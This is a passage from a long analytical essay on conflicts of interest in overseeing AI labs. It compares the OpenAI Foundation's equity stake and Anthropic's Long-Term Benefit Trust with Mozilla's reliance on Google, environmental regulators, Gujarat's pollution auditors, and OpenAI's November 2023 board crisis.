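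Mozilla's dependence thus helped Google, whether or not it softened Mozilla's criticism. The court allowed the payments partly because a ban would harm Firefox, and its ruling also preserved Google's much larger payments to companies such as Apple. Similarly, an official considering a penalty against OpenAI now has to accept that it would shrink a charity's endowment.

The government appealed, and the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) argues that Judge Mehta weighed the harm to Google's partners too early. The government reads a 1961 Supreme Court decision about the chemical company du Pont to mean that a court must first identify remedies that restore competition, and may consider hardship to others only when choosing among them. Judge Mehta acknowledged that leaving out a payment ban could "blunt the effectiveness"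 of his order. The government concludes that he sacrificed competition so that other companies could keep sharing a monopolist's profits.

That argument doesn't necessarily rule out an exemption for Firefox. The same brief concedes that if a partial ban and a complete one would both be effective, the court could consider which does less harm to third parties. Mozilla could then argue for its exemption again, citing the 0.6% estimate.

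But Mozilla took a broader position on appeal in August 2026. It urged the court to uphold the rejection of the ban and said the whole package of remedies had "effectively redressed the competitive effects of Google's conduct", according to MLex's *Mozilla says US court got it right against Google* (2026). It also warned again that it might have to stop making browsers. TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026) adds that Mozilla supports neither side in the wider case.

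Mozilla's change of position is the best evidence that dependence has affected its judgment. In 2025 it asked the court to spare small browsers, which would have protected Firefox while ending the payments to Apple and Samsung. In 2026 it defended a ruling that lets all the payments continue. An innocent explanation is that upholding the ruling was the surest way to keep Firefox's income, and a lawyer would probably have advised it. But Mozilla could have argued for Firefox's survival without vouching for the remedies' effect on Google's monopoly.

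Two groups that share Mozilla's concern about concentrated power took the opposite side. The American Antitrust Institute called for an end to payments for defaults in *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026), as did the Open Markets Institute in *Open Markets Urges Appeals Court to Restore Competition in Search*. The comparison is imperfect because neither group makes a browser. They had much less to lose than Mozilla if they misjudged the harm a ban would do to Firefox, and they may have given that harm too little weight.

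Google has used Mozilla's choice in its defence. It told the appeals court that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" Google because it gave their users the best experience, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The government replies that the choice is weak evidence because Google was weakening its rivals at the time. An endorsement from a nonprofit known for opposing large technology companies is still useful to Google.

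The government and Google jointly asked for oral argument to be held as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

### Savings and other income

Mozilla has tried to reduce its dependence on Google by selling subscriptions and advertising. Income from the two fell from $76 million in 2022 to $65 million in 2023, and royalties also fell. gHacks' *Firefox-maker Mozilla's boosted revenue significantly in 2023* (2024) argued that the decline should worry Mozilla, because these businesses were supposed to make up for shrinking search income.

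Mozilla's principles limit what it can earn from advertising, which leaves it more reliant on Google. It bought Anonym, a company that measures how well advertisements work without giving advertising platforms data on individual users, and it accepts that this approach will bring in less money. It also told the court that it would not copy another independent browser that earned more from advertising, because it considered that browser's practices inconsistent with its own.

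Mozilla has had much more success with saving. Its net assets grew fivefold between 2014 and 2023, and it now puts its reserves at about $1.4 billion. It is using some of this money to support alternatives to the large AI companies. Most of the savings presumably came from search payments, since Mozilla has had no other income of comparable size.

If Google stopped paying, Mozilla could run on its reserves for a while, but not permanently. Mozilla spent $496 million in 2023, and its net assets could have covered about two years and eight months at that rate with no income. An endowment that pays out 4% a year would need to be about $12.4 billion to cover Mozilla's 2023 spending, more than nine times what Mozilla had.

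### How does a contract differ from a stake?

Google can decline to renew its contract with Mozilla, but OpenAI Group can't take back the OpenAI Foundation's shares. OpenAI Group could dilute those shares by issuing more, though the Foundation appoints the directors who would have to approve that. The Foundation is therefore much better protected than Mozilla against retaliation by the company that funds it.

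How much Mozilla would lose by offending Google depends on what another search engine would pay. Let R be Google's yearly payment, A the best alternative offer, and q the amount by which a decision raises the chance that Google won't renew. The expected loss for each year of a new contract is

q × (R − A).

Suppose Google pays Mozilla $450 million a year, Microsoft would pay $200 million, and a public quarrel with Google raises the risk of non-renewal by four percentage points. The quarrel would then cost Mozilla an expected $10 million a year. If Microsoft would match Google's payment, the quarrel would cost nothing. This helps explain why Mozilla could leave Google in 2014, when Yahoo guaranteed it a minimum payment, and why it feared a ban on Google's payments that would leave Microsoft as the only large bidder.

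As in the earlier model of a delayed release, a safety halt would lower the value of the OpenAI Foundation's shares even if nobody wanted to retaliate and OpenAI's managers fully agreed with the halt. No rival bidder can protect the Foundation from that loss while it owns the shares.

Owning shares also gives a foundation a financial interest in more of the company's business than Mozilla has in Google's. Mozilla has been outspoken about Google products that bring it no income, but protective of the search payments. The Foundation can't criticize any part of OpenAI's business as freely, because anything that lowers OpenAI's expected profits lowers the value of the Foundation's shares.

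Mozilla, however, is under more pressure to survive from year to year. It has to pay its engineers, and losing Google's payments would force deep cuts within a few years. The Foundation could lose most of its wealth and still make every grant it has announced, so it has less excuse for letting money influence a decision.

Unlike Mozilla, the Foundation can also end its dependence by selling its shares, once they can be sold freely, and investing the proceeds in other assets. It would keep that money whatever it later decided about a model. Mozilla can save part of each payment from Google, but it still has to earn future payments.

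## What happens when a regulator owns the firm or an auditor is paid by it?

Researchers can't test how Mozilla would have behaved with a different source of income, but they have come closer to such a test with governments and auditors. In the United States, political scientists compared thousands of public and private facilities that had to obey the same environmental laws. In India, economists changed who paid the auditors at randomly chosen factories and measured whether the auditors became more honest.

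### Do regulators go easy on public utilities?

Governments own power plants, hospitals and waterworks that have to follow the same rules as private ones, but most research on regulation assumes that a government is policing private companies. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) asked whether government-owned facilities break the rules more often than private ones, and whether regulators punish them less when they do.

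They used the US Environmental Protection Agency's records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. The researchers adjusted for differences such as facility size, past violations, local poverty and unemployment, and which state the facility was in.

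| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any clean-air violation in a year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious clean-air violation in a year | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report on water quality | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | No |
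| Fine after a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The results on violations are consistent, but they are little help in judging oversight, since a public hospital might break more rules simply because it has less money. The results on punishment are more relevant. The clearest is on fines, which the estimates imply regulators imposed in roughly 20% of cases at public plants and 25% at private ones. The water result is weak evidence because chance could easily produce a difference that size. Konisky and Teodoro count it in their favour too, since their data cover nearly every large utility, but even complete records don't remove that problem.

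Their explanation starts from what a penalty costs the regulator. Let T be the harm of leaving a violation unpunished, P the cost of imposing a penalty, and r the chance that the violator gets the penalty overturned. The regulator acts when

T > P + r × T.

Regulators tend to face more political opposition, and a greater risk of being overruled, when the violator is public. When a regulator fines a city's waterworks, the people it is supposed to protect pay the fine, and a public body often has allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, lost a series of court cases over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, then got Congress to exempt the dam.

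OpenAI's nonprofit had a similar experience with r when it had to reinstate Altman, and the Foundation's stake now adds to P.

However, the study only indirectly tests what happens when a regulator owns the firm. Local governments owned 95% of the public water utilities and 87% of the public power plants, while federal and state agencies enforced the law, so the regulator was usually overseeing another government's property. State-owned facilities would be a better test, because state agencies do much of the enforcement. Konisky and Teodoro did not find that state-owned facilities had more general clean-air violations than private ones, but there were few state-owned facilities in the study. The results on enforcement varied between levels of government.

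Governments also face pressures that the Foundation doesn't. A mayor who raises water bills to pay for a new treatment plant may lose the next election, and a regulator may sympathise with her. The Foundation has no voters to satisfy and enough money to absorb a large loss, so it should find it easier to be strict. But voters can also dismiss officials who let their water become unsafe, and the public can't vote out the Foundation's directors.

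Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that Konisky warned against treating the findings as a simple case for privatisation, which can reduce accountability. He suggested giving public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply.

### The agency that collected the oil money

The US Minerals Management Service (MMS) had a direct interest in the industry it regulated. It leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their revenue, and enforced safety rules on their rigs. It brought in billions of dollars a year, most of which went to the Treasury. MMS employees received none of this money as pay, so the conflict of interest was institutional rather than personal, as it is at the Foundation.

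In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. Within a month of the explosion, the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which both regulated offshore drilling and collected revenue from it. A presidential commission later concluded that MMS had pursued revenue at the expense of safety. Separate bodies now lease the seabed, collect the revenue and enforce safety.

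The commission's conclusion is plausible, but MMS had other problems that could have caused the same failure. It had only a few dozen inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, and its expertise had not kept up as companies drilled in deeper water. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general also found that nearly a third of the staff in one revenue programme had accepted gifts from oil companies. As with the SSC and the Hugging Face attack, it is hard to tell how much of the failure was due to money and how much to a lack of staff and information.

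Problems remained after the break-up. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. That suggests that removing an overseer's financial interest does little good if the overseer still can't do its job.

After the explosion, the government suspended deepwater drilling for several months despite the lost income, so its financial interest didn't prevent a halt once the danger was obvious. The decisions before the accident were harder because a stricter rule would definitely have cost money for an uncertain benefit.

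MMS also lost less money from delays than the Foundation would. Oil left under the seabed this year can still earn royalties next year, but a customer who leaves OpenAI during a delay may never return. However, MMS faced pressure to bring in oil revenue for the federal budget every year, which the Foundation doesn't.

### A finance ministry with a tobacco company

Japan's finance ministry both regulates Japan Tobacco and holds the state's shares in it. Japan created the company from its state tobacco monopoly in 1985, and the law requires the state to keep more than a third of the shares. The ministry also approves cigarette prices, sets the rules for health warnings, and administers a tobacco law whose aims include the sound development of the industry and stable tax revenue.

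In 2018 Japan's parliament passed a weaker law on indoor smoking than the health ministry had proposed, after members of the governing party resisted the stricter version. The law exempted existing small restaurants, which the ministry estimated were more than half of all restaurants. Restaurant owners and tobacco farmers had their own reasons to oppose a strict ban, so the law might have been weakened even if the state had owned no shares in Japan Tobacco.

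The ministry would have a large interest in cigarette sales even if it owned no shares, because the government also taxes tobacco. At the 2024 dividend, the state's shares earned about 130 billion yen a year, while national and local tobacco taxes brought in about 2 trillion. The two interests can still conflict. A higher cigarette tax can reduce smoking and raise revenue at the same time, so a tax collector may welcome it, while a shareholder would usually lose money.

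The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, advises governments to clearly separate their role as owners of companies from their other functions, particularly market regulation. Its guidelines on state-owned enterprises aren't binding. Their main concern is fair competition, because a ministry that owns one company might write rules that hurt that company's rivals.

A government that regulates a company it owns can separate the two roles by moving the shares to another ministry. The state still receives the dividends, but the officials who write the rules no longer have to answer for the company's value. At the OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, the same board is responsible for both safety and the endowment.

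Japan's finance ministry resembles the Foundation in the size of its shareholding and in its overlapping roles. But the ministry has a legal duty to support the tobacco industry, so it may be doing what parliament asked. If the Foundation favoured OpenAI's profits over safety, it would be acting against its mission.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state requires many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could lose a client.

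Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly picked 233 of these for a new system, and the rest kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover a proper audit.
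- Independent technical staff revisited some factories without warning and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, an auditor whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

Auditors under the old system reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, or fine dust, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit.

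Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the factories they had not had to win as clients, so the change can't be due only to better auditors. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest reduction relative to the usual differences between factories. Most of it came from the worst polluters.

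The experiment is strong evidence that financial arrangements can corrupt an overseer's reports and that changing them can reduce harm. It doesn't show which change produced the results. The repeat measurements would have discouraged lying even if the factories had kept paying the auditors, and in the second year auditors also had a direct reward for accuracy. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment, which was only one of the changes the experiment tested.

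OpenAI Group can't dismiss the Foundation the way a factory in Gujarat could dismiss its auditor under the old system, and the Foundation's directors lose nothing personally if its endowment shrinks. Both differences should make the Foundation more honest than those auditors were.

The experiment applies much more directly to the outside groups that test OpenAI's models, because a group that publishes an embarrassing result may worry that OpenAI won't invite it back. That fear could affect even a nonprofit tester that takes no fee.

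But the Gujarat researchers could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again. The SSC has formally requested two delays, and there is no comparable way to check whether it should have requested more or fewer.

### Why a US auditor may not own a single share

The US Securities and Exchange Commission does not consider a financial auditor independent if the audit firm, or anyone who works on the audit, has a direct investment of any size in the client. The rule also covers their close family. In 2000, a review at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found more than 8,000 breaches of the independence rules, and almost half of its partners had reported at least one.

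The rule applies without proof that an investment distorted an audit. An auditor's bias is hard to detect, and investors need to trust the accounts without checking them again, so a ban takes less work than investigating each auditor's motives. Both reasons apply to the SSC, whose evidence the public mostly can't see. The Foundation owns about a fifth of OpenAI Group, and by this standard even one share would bar it from auditing the company's accounts.

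Unlike an auditor, the Foundation is an owner, so it may weigh its own interests. It can also halt a release, whereas an auditor can only report what it finds. But under OpenAI's structure, the Foundation's board is responsible for judging safety on behalf of people who own no shares. On safety questions, its duty is therefore closer to an auditor's than to an ordinary investor's.

US law bans auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, but it is less strict about fees. The company still pays its auditor, as factories in Gujarat did under the old system, although since 2002 a committee of independent directors has had to hire a listed company's auditor. The Gujarat experiment therefore tested a conflict of interest that US law allows. No comparable experiment has randomly given overseers shares in the companies they judged.

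### Should the US government own part of OpenAI?

The federal government now has to consider the same conflict with AI. In June 2026 the White House, citing national security, asked OpenAI to initially limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI delayed the wider release. A few days later, news broke that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company (The American Bazaar, *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO*, 2026, citing the Financial Times).

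Under the proposal, other leading AI companies would contribute similar stakes to a public fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth about $43 billion at the time and would be worth about $62 billion at November's valuation.

The idea predates the dispute over GPT-5.6, although the timing of the offer looks suspicious. Altman first raised the idea in 2025, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI published a proposal for a public wealth fund in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless called the offer a "political move" to win favour with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The offer could be meant both to advance the idea and to win favour.

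No deal appears to have followed. The talks were at an early stage in July, and in September Not For Private Gain still described the stake as a proposal. When the news broke, none of the other companies had indicated that it would take part, according to Tom's Hardware. The plan would probably need an act of Congress. The government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 under an existing law that subsidises chip factories, but according to Axios, a deal with AI companies probably couldn't rely on such a law.

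The administration has become comfortable with owning shares, though. It held stakes in 41 companies by December 2026, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, and President Trump had reportedly raised the idea of investing in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use.

The main danger, as Axios identified, is that the government would have a financial stake in its decisions about whether to limit an OpenAI model. The Foundation and the government could then each hold back a release, but both would lose money by doing so.

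If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 1%, a 5% stake held by the Treasury would lose about $625 million, which is less than 0.01% of annual federal spending. The Foundation would lose about 1% of its assets, because nearly all of them are OpenAI equity. The government already has an interest in OpenAI's success because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. If OpenAI becomes very profitable, that tax will bring in more than the dividends on a 5% stake.

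But a tax applies to every company, so if OpenAI delays a model and its customers move to another American company, the government can tax that company's profits instead. A stake in OpenAI alone would give the government a reason to protect OpenAI from its rivals, which is the kind of unfairness the OECD guidelines are meant to prevent. Stakes in all the leading AI companies would mostly remove that bias, but the government would still lose more money from a safety rule that slowed the whole industry than it would without those stakes.

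The larger pressure would probably be political. Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026, a gain that a president can advertise. One possibility is to put AI shares into investment accounts for American households. Voters would then see how much a delay cost them, but not the accident it prevented. The Foundation's directors don't face this pressure, which could matter even if the sums were small.

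Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger transfer. His bill would make the biggest AI companies pay a one-time tax of 50% in stock, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). His office valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion, enough for a yearly dividend of $1,000 per American, Tom's Hardware reported. The shares would carry votes, which the government could use to demand more caution. But as with the Foundation, owning the shares would also give it a financial reason not to, since a 1% fall in the fund would cost about $200 for every person in the country.

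### Would the Foundation supply the shares?

OpenAI has not ruled out taking the 5% from the Foundation's shares. If it did, the Foundation would give up stock worth about two and a half times its $25 billion grant commitment. Not For Private Gain argues that sparing OpenAI's other investors would give the company an advantage over competitors, whose investors would presumably have to pay.

Such a gift would also be hard to reconcile with the Foundation's mission. A fund that pays dividends to Americans benefits only a small part of humanity. And under the attorney general conditions, the Foundation holds its charitable assets in California for the benefit of Californians. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the government's shares won't come from those assets.

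The gift would slightly reduce the Foundation's own conflict of interest. Its stake would fall from 22% of the company to about 17%, so a 1% drop in the company's value would cost it $2.1 billion instead of $2.75 billion. That probably wouldn't change many decisions, since even halving the stake would not reverse the decision to release in the earlier example of a three-month delay.

The Foundation's board would decide whether to give the shares away, and most of its members also direct OpenAI Group, which would gain the government's goodwill at the charity's expense.

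## Does an overseer with no stake do better?

If the OpenAI Foundation's stake is the main threat to its judgment, overseers without a stake should do better. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, lets people who own none of its stock choose most of its directors. OpenAI's nonprofit also relied on directors without equity in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days.

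### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's overseer is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has five seats. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to list its shares, describes the LTBT as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". Their job is to help ensure that the company balances profit against its public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

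Trustees aren't allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly, so the company can't pay them in shares, which is how many listed companies pay their directors. The trust itself holds one share of a special class, Class T, which elects directors but has no claim on the company's value. In the earlier model of a delayed release, s is zero, so a delay that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth would cost the trust nothing.

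*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong contributor loops (2026), explains that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic says they consult the company when they do so. The founders helped to pick the first trustees. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, calling the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

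The trust had four trustees and one empty seat in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was the chair and the only one of the first five trustees still serving. The others were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust could at first elect one of the board's five directors, and would be able to elect three as time passed or the company met certain milestones. It now elects four of seven, and this power has no end date.

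*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a single Class F share, which the seven co-founders hold through a jointly owned company. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on nearly every matter except the trust's four seats, so the founders also choose who fills the other three. Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing new stock. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as those of public shareholders. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days.

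### Choosing directors is not a veto

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't order the company to hold back a model. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under the company's filing, so they can only choose directors and give advice.

If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could urge the directors to stop it. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace up to four of them and hope that the new ones would overrule management before the launch. At OpenAI, the SSC can halt the release itself.

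Anthropic has to notify the trustees before it transfers a sufficiently capable model or before a majority of its shares changes hands, according to loops. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article republished by Bilanz, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, but for most decisions the trust would have to work through the directors. Even the directors' role in a release is unclear. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

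Anthropic's directors also have to weigh stockholders' financial interests, which OpenAI Group's mission-only rule excludes from safety decisions. The lawyers who explained Anthropic's trust for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance wrote that the trustees, too, must use their powers to ensure that the company combines the pursuit of profit with its mission. So Anthropic has removed the overseer's stake but still has its directors weigh profit, while OpenAI has kept the overseer's stake but excluded profit from safety decisions.

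### What the trust has visibly done

The LTBT's main public acts are its appointments of directors, including Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. loops infers that it also chose Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on KSL.

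The trust has been slower to use its power than its design suggests. Jay Kreps, one of the directors it chose, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For more than four months, the trustees could have had a board majority by filling the seat, but they didn't. They had no financial reason to leave management with the deciding vote. They may have struggled to find a suitable director, or had too little time to search because they have demanding jobs elsewhere.

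The trust also wrote a closing commentary for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its progress towards its mission. Anthropic plans to publish the report every year. OpenAI's equivalent report appears to be overdue.

There is no public record of the trustees dismissing a director or opposing management. This could mean that Anthropic takes their advice, or that they seldom give advice it would dislike. The same uncertainty applies to the SSC's two formal delays, though those did hold up a model.

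### Can the founders overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the LTBT looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The list of trustees supports him. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who now sits on the SSC, was one of the first five but left to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic could reply that the trustees' task is to pick good directors, and that a former central banker knows a lot about making unpopular decisions under market pressure. That is a fair answer for ordinary appointments. But an overseer without a stake still has to estimate H, the harm a delay would avoid, and the current trustees would probably have to rely on others' estimates.

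Mowshowitz's more serious criticism is that, as he reads the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic is giving employees Class E stock, which carries votes only on certain limited matters. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, adds that an employee who leaves for a competitor loses these shares.

The trust was also difficult to change before the listing. Shareholders couldn't convert its special stock into ordinary shares without its consent, according to loops, who read the company's charter. An automated summary by Longterm Wiki describes one way to amend the trust's powers that required 85% of the voting power. Stokel-Walker says changing the present structure also takes substantial agreement among several groups.

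High thresholds are less reassuring if the groups that can meet them share a financial interest. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, which makes each founder's roughly 240 million ordinary shares worth about $21 billion. Many employees also own stock. The people who could overrule the trustees therefore have far more to lose from a delay than the trustees do.

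Anthropic gives several answers in its filing. It told investors that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions even if the trust's special share passed to someone not bound by the mission. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest commercial partners, hold mainly non-voting stock, which they can't use to outvote the trust.

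The case for flexibility is reasonable, since trustees can make mistakes and a company that could never correct them would also be taking a risk. Keeping suppliers from voting also protects the trust from some commercial pressure. But neither answer deals with a dispute in which the founders want to release a model and the trustees don't. If the founders deserve their reputation for caution, the trust will rarely need to resist them, but it was presumably meant for the times when they are wrong.

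Anthropic has dealt better with the complaint about secrecy. After loops and others called on it to publish the trust agreement, Rijo found the trust and founder agreements among the exhibits to the October filing. Outsiders can now check who may change the trust, while OpenAI still hasn't published the contract that gives the SSC its veto.

Power may also shift towards the LTBT over time. Once too few founders remain to keep the Class F share, the trust will have more influence over board elections than any other single party. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so other shareholders will need longer to replace them.

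### Money that reaches an overseer indirectly

A trustee who owns no shares in the company may still work for a nonprofit that could benefit from them. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that could give to nonprofits or support its mission in other ways. The shares were worth about $75 billion at the November price. Among the trustees, Shah runs a global health charity, Fontaine runs a think tank, Bernanke is a fellow at the Brookings Institution, and Stubbs teaches at Harvard. All four organisations raise money from donors.

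Suppose the fund gave away 5% of its value each year, or almost $3.8 billion, and 1% of that, about $38 million, went to one trustee's employer. If a delay lowered Anthropic's share price by 10%, the employer's gift would shrink by about $3.8 million. A 10% fall in OpenAI's share price would cost the OpenAI Foundation about $27.5 billion.

The trustee would have more to fear from offending whoever distributes the fund's money, since her employer could lose the whole $38 million. Her position would then be more like Mozilla's dependence on Google than the Foundation's dependence on its stake. One of the LTBT's first trustees, Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, has already left because of a potential conflict of interest.

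Outside safety groups can acquire a financial interest in Anthropic through their donors. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded research on AI risk, was an early investor in the company, as *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* notes. So was Dustin Moskovitz, who provides much of Coefficient Giving's funding. A group that depends on such donors may have more to spend when Anthropic's shares rise, even if it takes no money from the company.

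This isn't evidence that the groups are biased. Tallinn and Moskovitz were funding safety work before Anthropic existed, and a donor who owns the stock may still want to know if the company is dangerous. But the amounts could become very large. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the November price, those pledges would be worth about $120 billion, or about $195 billion with the Public Benefit Fund, which is more than the OpenAI Foundation owned at the end of 2025. Many of the people best qualified to judge Anthropic may eventually work for organisations funded by this money.

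Some charities already hold Anthropic shares without any say over the company. Rijo found two irrevocable agreements that let Dario Amodei vote charitable shareholders' shares. Those charities will gain or lose with the share price, but they can't use those votes to demand more or less caution.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four members of OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Three of them, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were outsiders with no equity in OpenAI. The fourth, Ilya Sutskever, was its chief scientist. The nonprofit's stake was reportedly only about 2%.

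The people whose cooperation the board needed had much more money at risk. Employees expected to sell shares at a reported $86 billion valuation of OpenAI, in a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Investors pressed for his return, and some looked into suing. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him.

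Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever himself signed their letter. Four days after dismissing Altman, the board agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had removed him stepped down.

The share sale can't explain the whole revolt. Many employees admired Altman, and the board had given them no detailed reason for dismissing him. In their letter, employees also complained that directors had said allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". An overseer with no stake can at least consider that possibility, but it is alarming to people whose jobs and savings depend on the company.

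The earlier model helps to explain why even a board indifferent to money might give way. Let m be the fraction of the dangerous work that would continue elsewhere if the staff left. Stopping the work at OpenAI then avoids only part of the harm, so an overseer without a stake should act only when

(1 − m) × H > B.

In the invented example of a three-month delay, H was 50,000 lives and B was 5,000, so the delay is worthwhile only if less than 90% of the work moves elsewhere. In 2023 almost the whole staff threatened to go to a company that already had OpenAI's computing power and a licence to much of its technology. The directors may have concluded that if they held firm, they would control a company with almost no staff and lose any influence over the work.

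The directors were also badly informed. Toner later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The nonprofit had almost no staff. An independent review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the directors dismissed Altman without a full inquiry and without warning key stakeholders. With better preparation, they might have made a case that some employees accepted.

The dispute may not have been about safety at all. Fortune writes that safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason for the dismissal, but according to Stokel-Walker, the review attributed it to a breakdown in trust. If the review is right, the episode is weak evidence of how directors without equity would judge a dangerous model. It is much better evidence of whether they can prevail against management.

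| | OpenAI's nonprofit in 2023 | OpenAI Foundation now | Anthropic's LTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in the company | About 2% (press report) | About 22% (estimate) | None |
| Power over directors | Its own board governed the company | Appoints all of them | Appoints four of seven |
| Power over a release | Could order management to stop | Can halt it | None directly |
| Who can overrule it | No shareholder | No shareholder, though they can dismiss some company directors | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

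The LTBT has the least money at risk of the three and the least power. If its directors dismissed Amodei, Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, and might be able to vote with the founders to weaken the trust. Taking away an overseer's stake removes one motive for approving a risky release, but it doesn't give the overseer investigators or information about what is happening in the laboratory, and it doesn't stop the company's employees from leaving.

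### Would shares give an overseer more weight?

A defender of the OpenAI Foundation could argue that investors will take a fellow owner more seriously than an overseer with no stake. When the Foundation halts a release, it loses money along with them, so they have reason to believe the danger is real. An overseer with no money at risk might halt releases too easily.

Some investors resent overseers who have no stake. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven US states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. A critic of the arrangement told Fortune that the directors could act "no matter how much damage it would inflict on Unilever". The independent directors had been willing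 to accept a loss for their mission, but Unilever undid their decision by selling the Israeli business over the board's objections.

The argument about credibility has some force, because a halt is more convincing when the Foundation loses money by ordering it. But the prospect of that loss also makes the Foundation less likely to order one. Investors would learn more from published test results, which don't require the overseer to own a stake in the company.

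Anthropic's listing also suggests that investors don't insist on an overseer with shares. They knew that a trust with no economic interest would choose most of the board, and that the founders would control most other votes. Anthropic still expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it, according to Zinner. Investors may have accepted the trust because they expected it to be weak. If so, a body with a real veto might have lowered the price, though it probably wouldn't have driven all of them away.

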